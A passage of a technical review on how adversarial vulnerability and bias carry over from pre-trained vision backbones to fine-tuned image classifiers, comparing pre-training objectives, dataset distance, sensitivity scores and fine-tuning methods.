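None of the seven methods uses masked image modelling. If supervised non-robust features are nearly useless for filling in patches, one might hope that a masked autoencoder (MAE) would be a safer starting point than a supervised backbone. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, found the opposite. They took the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with different kinds of pre-training, gave each version standard fine-tuning on ImageNet, and attacked it at ε = 0.5/255:

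| Pre-training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% |
| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% |

MAE is the weakest under both attacks, although it has the second-highest clean accuracy. The gaps between models are smaller under AutoAttack, and PeCo drops from above the supervised model to below it. At a perturbation size of 1/255, no model has more than 0.4% accuracy under AutoAttack.

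PeCo and BEiT also mask patches, so masking alone can't be the problem. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method predicts. MAE reconstructs the raw pixels of the hidden patches, while BEiT and PeCo predict which code from a fixed vocabulary summarises each patch's content. To reproduce pixels exactly, a model must learn fine texture as well as shape, and it may keep using that texture to classify images.

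Two measurements are good evidence that MAE depends more on fine detail than the other models do. When Huang and colleagues removed fine detail from clean images, MAE lost the most accuracy. The gradients of its loss were also larger at medium and high frequencies, where most of an ordinary adversarial perturbation lies. These results are less direct evidence that predicting pixels is the cause, because BEiT and PeCo predict codes from separately trained networks, which add knowledge from their own training. Pre-training two MAE models, one to predict sharp pixels and the other blurred ones, would test the cause directly.

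The setting is also unusual because the source and target datasets are both ImageNet. The supervised model seems to have learned from ImageNet labels alone, so it would count as trained from scratch here. If so, MAE pre-training made the network easier to fool than no pre-training, and MoCo v3 made it slightly harder to fool. It is unclear whether either effect would persist on a different target dataset. Downstream Transfer Attack also found MAE to be more vulnerable on ten other datasets, where its fine-tuned models were far easier to fool with the universal perturbation PAP than those with DINO or supervised pre-training.

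These findings don't refute Li and colleagues. A masked model can benefit little from a supervised network's non-robust features and still depend on other non-robust features, and supervised fine-tuning can add more. But poor transfer of features between objectives doesn't guarantee a robust backbone. In Li and colleagues' own CIFAR10 tests, even encoders trained only on supposedly robust features lost almost all their accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The supervised encoder kept 3.52% accuracy and the contrastive one 0.23%.

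Changing the objective can still help indirectly. In *Beyond Pretrained Features*, You, Liu and colleagues (2023) pre-trained a network to remove heavy noise from whole images instead of filling in hidden patches. They then kept the decoder, the half of the network that most users discard, and used it to remove noise from each image before classification. They report robustness on a par with adversarial training. Because the protection comes from cleaning the input, this result provides little evidence about which features the encoder passes on.

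None of the experiments described here fully fine-tuned DINOv2 or CLIP. They kept the encoder frozen, the setting in which differences between objectives were clearest among the ResNets. A useful test would be to fully fine-tune DINOv2, CLIP and a supervised transformer of the same size on the same targets, with matched augmentation, and compare them under AutoAttack.

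## Does the distance between source and target data matter?

A backbone learns its features from the source images, but users often apply those features to very different images. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so features learned from it should suit Pets, but the synthetic letters in Alphabet look like almost nothing in ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues suspected that such a mismatch makes the fine-tuned model less robust, so they measured how far each of their seven target datasets lies from ImageNet.

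Their measure was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Any function that turns an image into a number has one average over the source dataset and another over the target dataset. MMD searches a set of allowed functions for the one whose two averages differ most. If the allowed functions are weighted sums of the backbone's embedding, with a weight vector of length 1, the largest difference equals the straight-line distance between the two average embeddings:

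MMD(S, T) = ‖ (1/n) Σ f(sᵢ) − (1/m) Σ f(tⱼ) ‖,

where f is the pre-trained feature extractor, the sᵢ are n source images and the tⱼ are m target images. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, and the averages are (1.0, 0.0) for the source and (0.4, 0.8) for the target. The distance is then √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0.

This form of MMD compares only averages, so it doesn't measure how varied each dataset is. Its scale also depends on the backbone. Doubling the magnitude of the embeddings would double every distance, so a threshold found with one network doesn't apply to another.

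### Seven points

Zhang and colleagues found that the decline ratio tended to rise with distance from ImageNet and was almost 100% beyond a distance of about 1.0. But the claim about distances above 1.0 rests on only two of the seven datasets, CIFAR10 (tiny images, 98.6%) and Alphabet (synthetic letters, 97.1%). The other five, all ordinary photographs, have decline ratios between 69.7% and 82.5%.

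These two datasets also account for much of the overall trend. With them at the far end, the rank correlation between distance and decline ratio would average about 0.6 even if the five photographic datasets were in random order.

The attack matters too. Under AutoAttack, the fine-tuned Pets model has a decline ratio of 98.8%, although many of its breeds are also ImageNet classes. A strong enough attack can therefore raise the decline ratio to nearly 100% on a dataset close to ImageNet, as it does on distant ones.

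The decline ratios also depend heavily on how the models were trained. In the paper's first version, *Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021), the fully fine-tuned models had decline ratios of 99.5% on Cars and 97.9% on Food. In the published version, neither is above 82.5%. Clean accuracy also changed, so the training procedure probably did too. The distance from ImageNet to Cars presumably stayed the same, yet the decline ratio on Cars fell by at least 17 points, which is more than the spread among the five photographic datasets.

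In another experiment in the first version, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained one backbone on 200,000 ImageNet images and another on 200,000 images from an expanded Alphabet dataset. The letter backbone produced more robust models, with lower decline ratios on all seven targets. A simple distance rule would predict the opposite, because photographs are surely further from letters than from other photographs.

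CIFAR10 offers the fairest comparison because clean accuracy was nearly equal, at 81.43% with the ImageNet backbone and 80.17% with the letter backbone. Under PGD-10, accuracy was 2.12% and 36.55%, respectively. The second figure may be inflated, since PGD-10 often failed against models trained from scratch, and a model that inherits little from the letter backbone probably resembles one of those. Still, the result suggests that distance alone doesn't determine robustness. A distant backbone may do little harm if few of its features respond to the target images.

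Pre-training on the ImageNet subset also gave a decline ratio of only 27.8% on Alphabet, compared with 97.1% for the full dataset. Both sources consist of photographs, which are very different from letters.

### How steep the features are

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a mechanism. They measured local Lipschitzness, which is the steepness of the feature extractor around particular images. Like the slope of a hill, it is a ratio of rise to run:

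steepness = (1/n) Σ max over xᵢ′ of ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖∞.

Here xᵢ′ is a slightly altered copy of image xᵢ. The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in the embedding's values, and the denominator is the largest change to any colour value. Unlike the Lipschitz constant in Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, which covers every possible input, this measure covers only small changes to the images the user cares about.

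On Alphabet images, the steepness was 367.4 for features trained on ImageNet and 32.9 for features trained on Alphabet, so the same small change to an image can move the ImageNet features about 11 times as far. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that ImageNet features fit letters badly, and then penalised steepness during fine-tuning.

The comparison lacks a measurement of the ImageNet features on ImageNet photographs. If the features are just as steep there, the cause is the backbone, not the distance. The scale of the embedding is also arbitrary. Dividing the ImageNet extractor's outputs by 11 and multiplying the classifier's weights by 11 would reduce the steepness to about 33 without changing any prediction. Assessing robustness therefore requires considering the features and the classifier together.

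### What a linear classifier inherits

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) does this for linear probing. The classifier's score for class j is sⱼ = wⱼ · f(x), where wⱼ is its weight vector for that class. If an attack moves the embedding f(x) by a vector v, the score changes by wⱼ · v. The size of this change is at most ‖wⱼ‖‖v‖, because a dot product is largest in magnitude when both vectors lie along the same line.

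The cross-entropy loss, in turn, changes by at most twice the largest change in any class score. Averaging over n images gives the first theorem:

average extra loss under attack ≤ 2 · maxⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ · A,

where A = (1/n) Σ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖f(xᵢ + δ) − f(xᵢ)‖₂.

A is the adversarial sensitivity score, the average distance that the worst allowed perturbation moves the embedding. Computing it requires no labels or fine-tuning. The theorem adds a term for sampling error to cover new images from the same distribution. With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, that term is about 1.4% of the largest possible loss.

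The second theorem gives a condition under which no allowed perturbation can change the prediction y:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ min over j ≠ y of (s_y − sⱼ) / ‖w_y − wⱼ‖₂.

The right-hand side is the distance from the embedding to the nearest decision boundary. If no perturbation can move the embedding that far, the prediction will not change.

Suppose a classifier has weights (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and a cat photograph has the embedding (3, 1). The photograph scores 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", a gap of 2. The weight vectors differ by (1, −1), which has length √2, so the embedding is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 from the decision boundary.

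If the worst perturbation moves the embedding by 1.0, the photograph is still classified as a cat. The first theorem limits the rise in loss to at most 2 × 1 × 1.0 = 2, but a move of 1.0 straight towards the boundary raises the loss only from 0.13 to 0.44. If the worst perturbation moves the embedding by 2.0, the photograph may be classified as a dog, but only if the move is roughly towards the boundary. A move of 2.0 parallel to the boundary changes neither the loss nor the classification.

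The theorems can therefore guarantee robustness, but a high sensitivity score doesn't prove that a model is vulnerable. In Nern and colleagues' experiments with the ImageNet backbone described next, the bound on the extra loss was 14 to 55 times the actual increase.

### Sensitivity on near and distant images

That backbone was a WideResNet-50-2 with adversarial pre-training on ImageNet. Nern and colleagues froze it, resized all images to 256 by 256 pixels, and attacked with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 1/255. On ImageNet itself, the sensitivity score was 1.27. These are the results for three target datasets:

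| Target dataset | Original size | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (landscapes and streets) | 150 × 150 | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 32 × 32 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST (greyscale clothing) | 28 × 28 | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |

This supports a distance effect. Only the images differ, since the network, attack and input size are the same throughout and the scores don't depend on any target classifier. The backbone is about 42 times as sensitive on greyscale clothing as on its own source data. Adversarial pre-training apparently made the features stable around ImageNet photographs but not everywhere.

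But the scores also follow the amount of enlargement exactly. Nern and colleagues enlarged Intel photographs by a factor of 1.7 in each direction, CIFAR10 images by 8 and Fashion-MNIST images by about 9. Each original CIFAR10 pixel then becomes a block of 64 pixels with no fine detail. An attack on the enlarged image can add such detail, and the backbone learned from photographs in which fine detail is informative.

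### Separating resolution from content

Nern and colleagues checked this by enlarging the CIFAR10 images less and training a new linear classifier each time:

| CIFAR10 images enlarged to | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Decline ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 83% |
| 128 × 128 | 12.7 | 86% | 57% | 34% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2 | 64% | 48% | 25% |

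The photographs show the same objects in every row, yet halving the width and height more than triples accuracy under attack. Most of the weakness at full size therefore comes from how the images were enlarged. The score at 64 by 64 is still more than six times the ImageNet score. Nern and colleagues attribute this gap to a remaining difference between the datasets, but part of it could also come from the unfamiliar input size, since the backbone was pre-trained on much larger images.

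Other studies also find that resolution matters by itself. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes and tested many architectures. Attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

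Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, offer an explanation for adversarial vulnerability when extra pixels add no content. They estimate that CIFAR10 images, which have 3,072 colour values, vary locally in only about 9 to 32 independent directions. Training constrains a network's behaviour along those directions but leaves it largely unconstrained along the rest. For a two-layer network with standard training, they prove that the change per colour value needed to fool it shrinks towards zero as the number of unused directions grows. This explanation fits a model fine-tuned on enlarged images better than it fits Nern and colleagues' frozen backbone, which learned from photographs with real detail.

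Enlarging images doesn't have to cause this weakness. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) rejects the assumption that more dimensions always mean more vulnerability, using the example of handwritten digits enlarged by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. A classifier could average each block back into one pixel, and an attacker would then gain nothing from the larger image, but ordinary networks don't reliably learn to do this.

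An experimenter can impose the same limit on the attack. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) studied detectors that flag images from unfamiliar datasets, using CIFAR images enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels to 384 by 384. The detectors were harder to fool when the attack could change the images only before they were enlarged. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' seven-dataset comparison with this restriction would show how much of the CIFAR10 result comes from resolution.

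Nern and colleagues' second backbone shows the effect of image content more clearly because all its inputs were 32 by 32. It was adversarially pre-trained on CIFAR100, and its sensitivity score was 1.0 on CIFAR100, 0.98 on CIFAR10, 1.05 on Intel Image and 2.11 on Fashion-MNIST. Fashion-MNIST's greyscale clothing images still stand out, but by a factor of about two, compared with 42 for the first backbone.

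They also made CIFAR100 more distant by corrupting the images, which leaves the resolution unchanged. The strongest noise raised the score from 0.835 to 0.949 and the decline ratio from 30% to 36%. The strongest zoom blur raised them to 1.195 and 44%. These experiments are good evidence that a shift in the data alone can reduce robustness when the backbone is frozen, though the effect is much smaller than we would expect from the ImageNet scores.

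Even a reliable sensitivity score doesn't determine the decline ratio, because the target task also matters. With the CIFAR100 backbone, Fashion-MNIST had twice the sensitivity of CIFAR10 but a lower decline ratio (33% against 40%). Fashion-MNIST's classes may be further apart in the embedding, which would give each image a wider margin.

### Scores from different backbones

The CIFAR100 backbone's score of 1.05 on Intel Image is not evidence that it is more robust than the ImageNet backbone, which scored 2.75, because the first score comes from attacks at 8/255 and the second from attacks at 1/255. The two networks also have different architectures, and their embeddings may differ in scale, which would change the score without changing any prediction.

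Source and target images can also differ in size. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, in many untrained networks, sensitivity to small ℓ∞ perturbations grows with the square root of the number of input values. A 256 by 256 pixel image has 64 times as many values as a 32 by 32 one, so such a network would be about eight times as sensitive at the larger size. Training changes that figure, but there is no reason to expect it to cancel the effect.

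A fairer comparison would use the same ε and input size for both backbones and divide how far each embedding moves by its distance to the nearest decision boundary. Rescaling the embedding doesn't change that ratio.

### Distance and clean accuracy

Distance also affects which features are useful. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2020) compared standard and adversarially pre-trained backbones by their clean accuracy on new datasets, with little more than the last layer retrained. It measured distance with the earth mover's distance, the least total effort needed to rearrange one cloud of points into another.

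The further the target was from the source, the better the adversarially pre-trained features did relative to the standard ones. With ImageNet as the source, the adversarially pre-trained features scored 76.90% on house numbers, compared with 50.46% for the standard features. On dog breeds, a closer target, they scored 66.25%, compared with 88.39% for the standard features.

Resolution could explain this too, since the house numbers are tiny images and the dogs are full-size photographs. But the pattern also appeared with CIFAR100 as the source, where all the targets had about the same resolution. Standard features gave higher accuracy on CIFAR10 (80.18% against 74.47%), while adversarially pre-trained features gave higher accuracy on MNIST (94.96% against 79.46%) and house numbers (70.61% against 55.60%). This would make sense if many non-robust features predict labels only on data similar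 to the source. Terzi and colleagues measured only clean accuracy here, so their results don't show whether the models for distant targets are easier to fool.

### After full fine-tuning

Most of the controlled evidence on distance comes from models with frozen backbones, but Zhang and colleagues' seven-dataset result comes from full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes the feature extractor, so a sensitivity score measured beforehand no longer describes the final model. Nern and colleagues found that this score did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning.

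The clearest example is Fashion-MNIST, which had the highest initial sensitivity but was no longer the least robust dataset after full fine-tuning. With the ImageNet backbone, its accuracy under attack rose from 0% with linear probing to 63.5% with full fine-tuning, while CIFAR10's rose from 15.8% to only 38.4%.

Similarly, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* found that ResNet backbones' vulnerability to per-image attacks on ImageNet predicted their vulnerability on other datasets after linear probing, but hardly at all after full fine-tuning. Distance from the source data is therefore a more useful warning sign when freezing the backbone than when updating it.

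## How does the fine-tuning method change what is inherited?

With linear probing, the target data can only change how the last layer uses the backbone's existing features, whereas full fine-tuning can change the features themselves. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning falls in between, because it updates or adds only a small set of weights. Full fine-tuning should therefore remove the most inherited weakness, although training may not change every weight it can. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that their fully fine-tuned models were more robust than their linear probes.

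### Why a sensitivity can survive fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a linear classifier. For an image x with label y (0 or 1), the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights w is

(σ(w·x) − y)·x, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In a linear model with weights w, the gradient of the loss on an image x is always a multiple of x. Each fine-tuning step therefore changes w by a weighted sum of the target images, so the total change is one too. If there are fewer target images than colour values in each image, some directions are perpendicular to all of the images, and w keeps its pre-trained value along those directions.

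Suppose an image has only two values, pre-training gave the weights (0.5, 2), and the only target image is (1, 0) with y = 1. The score is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 0.62, so the gradient is (−0.38, 0). With a learning rate of 1, the first three steps change the weights to (0.88, 2), (1.17, 2) and (1.41, 2). The second weight never changes because the image's second value is 0.

An attacker who shifts the image's second value by −0.6 therefore lowers the fine-tuned model's score by 1.2, however long fine-tuning lasts. A model trained from scratch, starting at (0, 0), keeps a second weight of zero, so the same shift doesn't change its score. The fine-tuned model misclassifies the shifted image after one or two steps but classifies it correctly after three, because fine-tuning has by then raised its score on the clean image (its margin) above 1.2 without changing its sensitivity to the shift.

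Now suppose there are two target images, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), both with y = 1. The second value varies a little but is unrelated to the label. If the weights again start at (0.5, 2), the first step raises the first weight by about 0.38 and lowers the second by about 0.005. So fine-tuning on target data can erase an inherited sensitivity, but only slowly if the data hardly vary in that direction.

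The second case is probably closer to a real network. Each filter in the first layer of a ResNet-18 takes a patch of 147 colour values as input, and a single photograph contains thousands of patches, so few directions in that input space are likely to lie completely outside the span. But photographs vary much less in fine detail than in broad light and shade, and adversarial perturbations consist largely of fine detail. Weight decay also shrinks weights in every direction, including those outside the span. The linear argument explains how a sensitivity can survive fine-tuning, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

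### A yellow square in the source data

Salman and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 by building a preference into the backbone. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, left the labels unchanged and pre-trained the backbone on the altered dataset. The target data contained no yellow squares. After fine-tuning, they added the square to test images and counted how many correct classifications became wrong. They used a backbone pre-trained on unaltered ImageNet as a control, since a square can also cause mistakes by hiding part of an object.

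Across the target datasets, models built on the altered backbone made more mistakes than the controls, and the difference was larger with a frozen backbone than after full fine-tuning. When Salman and colleagues repeated the test with other architectures on CIFAR10, full fine-tuning seemed to remove more of the effect than it had with ResNet-18. Most of Zhang and colleagues' results also come from ResNet-18, so they may overstate how much models inherit under full fine-tuning.

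Adding the square to more source images made the pre-trained model more sensitive to it, but the fine-tuned model's sensitivity showed no clear trend with the number of altered images. A backbone's reliance on a pattern may therefore be a poor predictor of how strongly the fine-tuned model relies on it.

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the preference by adding the square to target images at random, so that the square no longer predicted any class. This removed the preference with full fine-tuning, but not completely with a frozen backbone. The result resembles the two-image example, in which variation unrelated to the label slowly shrinks a weight. Such variation can only shrink weights that training updates.

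A yellow square changes a few pixels by far more than the budgets in the rest of this report allow, so it isn't a non-robust feature in the usual sense. The same is true of the natural patterns that Salman and colleagues tested. They overlaid a chain-link fence or a yellow circle on CIFAR10 images, because ImageNet models associate these with the classes "chainlink fence" and "tennis ball". The overlays skewed the predictions of both linear probes and fully fine-tuned models towards particular CIFAR10 classes, but had little effect on models trained from scratch. This is good evidence that preferences carry over in general, but weaker evidence about the faint patterns that adversarial examples exploit.

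### How much target data does it take to overwrite a preference?

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic about fine-tuning. They fine-tuned all the layers of ResNet50 models to recognise 11 attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes, in photographs of celebrities. One backbone had already learned to tell men from women, and three control backbones had learned other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the model wrongly predicted the attribute.

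With 1,024 target images, the gendered backbone produced more bias than the controls on only four of the 11 attributes, and more target data removed those differences too. The difference disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags, which are harder to spot and more strongly correlated with gender in the data. Models trained from scratch were less biased than either kind of fine-tuned model, but they were also less accurate until they had the full dataset of roughly 130,000 images.

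Small changes to the target data also helped. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and a model fine-tuned from the self-supervised MoCo backbone wrongly predicted eye bags 46 percentage points more often for men than for women. Raising the women's share to 30%, with the number of images unchanged, reduced the gap to 27 points without lowering accuracy. At 40%, the gap was 5 points, but accuracy fell slightly.

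Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network. This explains the yellow square result, but not Salman and colleagues' experiment with faces, in which they fine-tuned the whole network. They pre-trained a model to classify faces as young or old, using data in which most of the old faces were men. After full fine-tuning on 10,000 faces balanced by age and gender, the model was still more sensitive to gender than one from an unbiased backbone. The source and target tasks were the same, so the model may have fitted the new data well without changing much.

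Freezing the backbone doesn't always preserve a bias. Wang and Russakovsky cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which retraining only the last layer, on much more data, helped models overcome misleading correlations. This should work if the backbone also has features that track the real attribute, because the last layer can then give those features more weight.

Fine-tuning can also add new preferences. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely models associate certain objects with men or women before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on larger datasets was more likely to introduce new biased associations. Supervised models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, kept more of their old associations than self-supervised models did. But the self-supervised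 ResNets were pre-trained only on the smaller ImageNet, so either the labels or the amount of pre-training data could explain the difference.

In standard fine-tuning, the target data usually leave intact the link between the label and patterns too faint to see. Adversarial fine-tuning makes these patterns unreliable while the model trains. This is the closest substitute for correcting them by collecting more photographs, which can be done for a known gender imbalance but not for thousands of patterns nobody can see.

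### Robustness rises and then falls

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Kunyang Li and colleagues measure adversarial robustness during fine-tuning. They study 231 models fine-tuned with seven methods. The backbone is ViT-Base, a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. They attack the models on five datasets: CIFAR10, CIFAR100, Caltech256 (everyday objects), CUB200 (bird species) and Stanford Dogs (dog breeds). Each attack uses 15 steps of PGD at ε = 1/255, and they repeat it every 50 training steps at first and less often later.

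Besides full fine-tuning and linear probing, they tested five parameter-efficient methods:

- BitFit trains only the bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output.
- LoRA adds a trainable change to the attention weights, built from two small matrices.
- Adapter inserts small trainable layers into the network.
- Compacter also inserts small layers but describes them with far fewer numbers.
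- (IA)³ learns factors that scale the network's internal signals up or down.

On Caltech256, models trained with BitFit, LoRA, Adapter and full fine-tuning reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Their accuracy under attack rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training, roughly 89% lower than their clean accuracy. Robustness fell slightly more slowly with LoRA and Adapter.

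Some simple explanations don't fit this fall. If the models had become so confident that PGD lost its gradient, accuracy under attack would have risen. Learning difficult images late in training would add fragile correct answers, but it wouldn't make the model misclassify attacked images it had previously got right. Ordinary overfitting is also unlikely to be the main cause. When Kunyang Li and colleagues, in a separate test, fine-tuned models on one visual style, such as photographs or sketches, and tested them on others, accuracy on the unfamiliar styles levelled off instead of falling sharply.

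### Comparing the seven methods

To compare whole training runs, Kunyang Li and colleagues plotted the clean and adversarial accuracy of each model at every checkpoint. They kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures and calculated the area under the resulting curve. If a single checkpoint with 90% clean accuracy and 25% adversarial accuracy beat all the others, the area would be 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. These are the areas, along with the share of weights that each method trains:

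| Method | Weights trained | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Caltech256 | CUB200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| BitFit | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
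| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

BitFit and Compacter did best overall. BitFit came first on both CIFAR datasets and second on the other three, where Compacter came first.

According to the paper's text, linear probing and full fine-tuning underperform on every dataset, and both are below the average in each column. But both beat Adapter on Caltech256 and CUB200, and linear probing also beats LoRA on Caltech256.

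These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that methods working in or around the attention layers balance accuracy and robustness better than those making peripheral changes. The paper classes BitFit as peripheral, yet it ranks in the top two on every dataset. Adapter changes the network near its attention layers but is below average on four of the five datasets.

The share of weights that a method trains fits the results slightly better. On Caltech256 and CUB200, the three methods that train between 0.07% and 0.13% of the weights all beat the three that train more than 1%. Linear probing trains the fewest weights but doesn't follow this pattern, perhaps because it can't adapt the features at all. The pattern is also absent on CIFAR10, so it is weak evidence at most.

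The text also misreports some of these results. It reports Compacter's lead over the average as 57.5% on Caltech256 and 24% on Stanford Dogs, but the table lists 24% for Caltech256 and 57.5% for Stanford Dogs. The text also swaps BitFit's leads on the two CIFAR datasets. It reports full fine-tuning on CIFAR100 as 20% below the average, but the table lists 30%.

The linear-probing results are also in doubt because the paper lists a learning rate of 0.00001 for most of these datasets, a hundredth of the usual rate in its tests on unfamiliar styles. If that rate is correct, the linear probes may have been undertrained. But the paper's search procedure multiplies a base rate by ten for this method, so it couldn't have produced a value that low. Someone seems to have divided by ten instead, either in the code or only in the table. BitFit has the same discrepancy and still did very well.

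The areas need careful interpretation because they reflect the best checkpoints, even if nobody would deploy them. An area can't exceed the highest adversarial accuracy a model reached, so BitFit's 0.33 on Caltech256 means it reached at least 33% at some point, well above the "about 25%" in the text. Someone who trains to the end gets little benefit from that peak. The paper gives no areas for the final models alone. Its table also has no error bars, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

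### Does the weakness come from the target data?

Kunyang Li and colleagues suspect that features learned in pre-training are relatively robust to attacks on the target task. In their account, the model first learns to use these features during fine-tuning, which raises both clean and adversarial accuracy. As it fits the target data more closely, it picks up non-robust features and becomes more vulnerable to attack. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute this vulnerability to the backbone.

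The rise and fall isn't conclusive, because inheritance can produce the same curve. The new last layer starts with random weights, so neither accuracy can be high at first. Later in training, the model may give more weight to non-robust features that were in the backbone all along, especially if they help with difficult images.

Linear probing could help show whether robustness falls because the model learns new fragile features or because it relies more on those it already has. A frozen backbone can't learn new features, so if robustness falls during linear probing, training on the target data must be making the last layer rely more on existing fragile features. Kunyang Li and colleagues report that robustness rises and then falls with all methods, but in their detailed description of Caltech256 they mention only BitFit, LoRA, Adapter and full fine-tuning, not linear probing.

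On NICO, swapping in an adversarially trained backbone made the fine-tuned model far more robust, even though the target data stayed the same. This result also conflicts with the strong version of the target-data account.

### The derivation behind the target-data account

Kunyang Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that updating more weights makes a model more vulnerable. Their data resemble the toy example of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and d weak ones. Each weak feature equals η·y plus noise with standard deviation 1. The pre-trained classifier ignores the strong feature and gives each weak one a weight of 1/d. Fine-tuning then adds another 1/d to k of these weights.

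The average score for the correct class is (k + d)η/d. They give the variance of the score as (k + d)/d². For 99% accuracy, the average must be at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero, which leads to

η ≥ 2.33/√(k + d).

With full fine-tuning, k equals d, and the bound falls from 2.33/√d to 2.33/√(2d). Kunyang Li and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning lets the model rely on a larger number of weaker features, which makes it more vulnerable.

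But when k equals d, fine-tuning has doubled every weight. The score doubles and its sign stays the same, so the classifier gives the same answer for every image and the bound shouldn't change.

The mistake is in the variance. The formula treats each updated feature as if it came with a second, independent copy, and averaging independent copies reduces noise. In fact it is the same feature with twice the weight, so its noise doubles along with its signal. The correct variance is

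(d − k)·(1/d)² + k·(2/d)² = (d + 3k)/d²,

which gives

η ≥ 2.33·√(d + 3k)/(d + k).

With 10,000 weak features, the bound under the original formula falls from 0.0233 before fine-tuning to 0.0165 after full fine-tuning. The corrected formula gives 0.0233 in both cases. With partial fine-tuning, the corrected bound is at most 6% higher, peaking when a third of the weights change. So in this model, the number of updated weights hardly affects the bound.

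Correcting the variance doesn't fix the wider argument. The strong feature has a weight of zero before and after fine-tuning, so the model can't represent a shift from robust to non-robust features. If an attacker moves every weak feature by more than η against the true class, the average score changes sign for any k. Linear probing has the smallest k, so the original bound also implies that it is the most robust of the seven methods, but it has the smallest area on three of the five datasets.

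The target-data account could still be right for other reasons, but this derivation doesn't support it.

### Which old weaknesses survive each method?

A more direct approach is to craft adversarial examples on the original backbone and try them on the fine-tuned model. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, did this with three self-supervised vision transformers. Their attack moves the backbone's representation of an image as far as possible from the original, without using any class labels. They fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on Imagenette, a subset of ten easily distinguished classes. This is the accuracy under attack:

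| Backbone | No fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA left nearly all of the old weakness in place, while full fine-tuning made most of these particular perturbations harmless. An attack that did use class labels produced similar results, with 5% to 6% accuracy after LoRA and 76% to 92% after full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned models may still be vulnerable, because an attacker with access to their new weights could craft new perturbations.

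The results seem to contradict those of Zheng and colleagues, whose perturbations nearly always still worked after full fine-tuning. This was true even on MAE, which both studies tested.

Several differences could explain this. Zheng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10 colour levels, while Pulfer and colleagues generally set an image-quality target equivalent to a typical change of about 2.5 levels. Zheng and colleagues also searched for the layers where each backbone is easiest to disrupt, which in MAE were the first three. Early layers may change less during fine-tuning than the final representation, which Pulfer and colleagues attacked.

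The amount of target data may also matter. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on more than a million ImageNet photographs, which can change the weights far more than fine-tuning on a dataset such as Pets. Wang and Russakovsky found that inherited bias fades as target data increase, which would fit this explanation, though nobody has tested it here.

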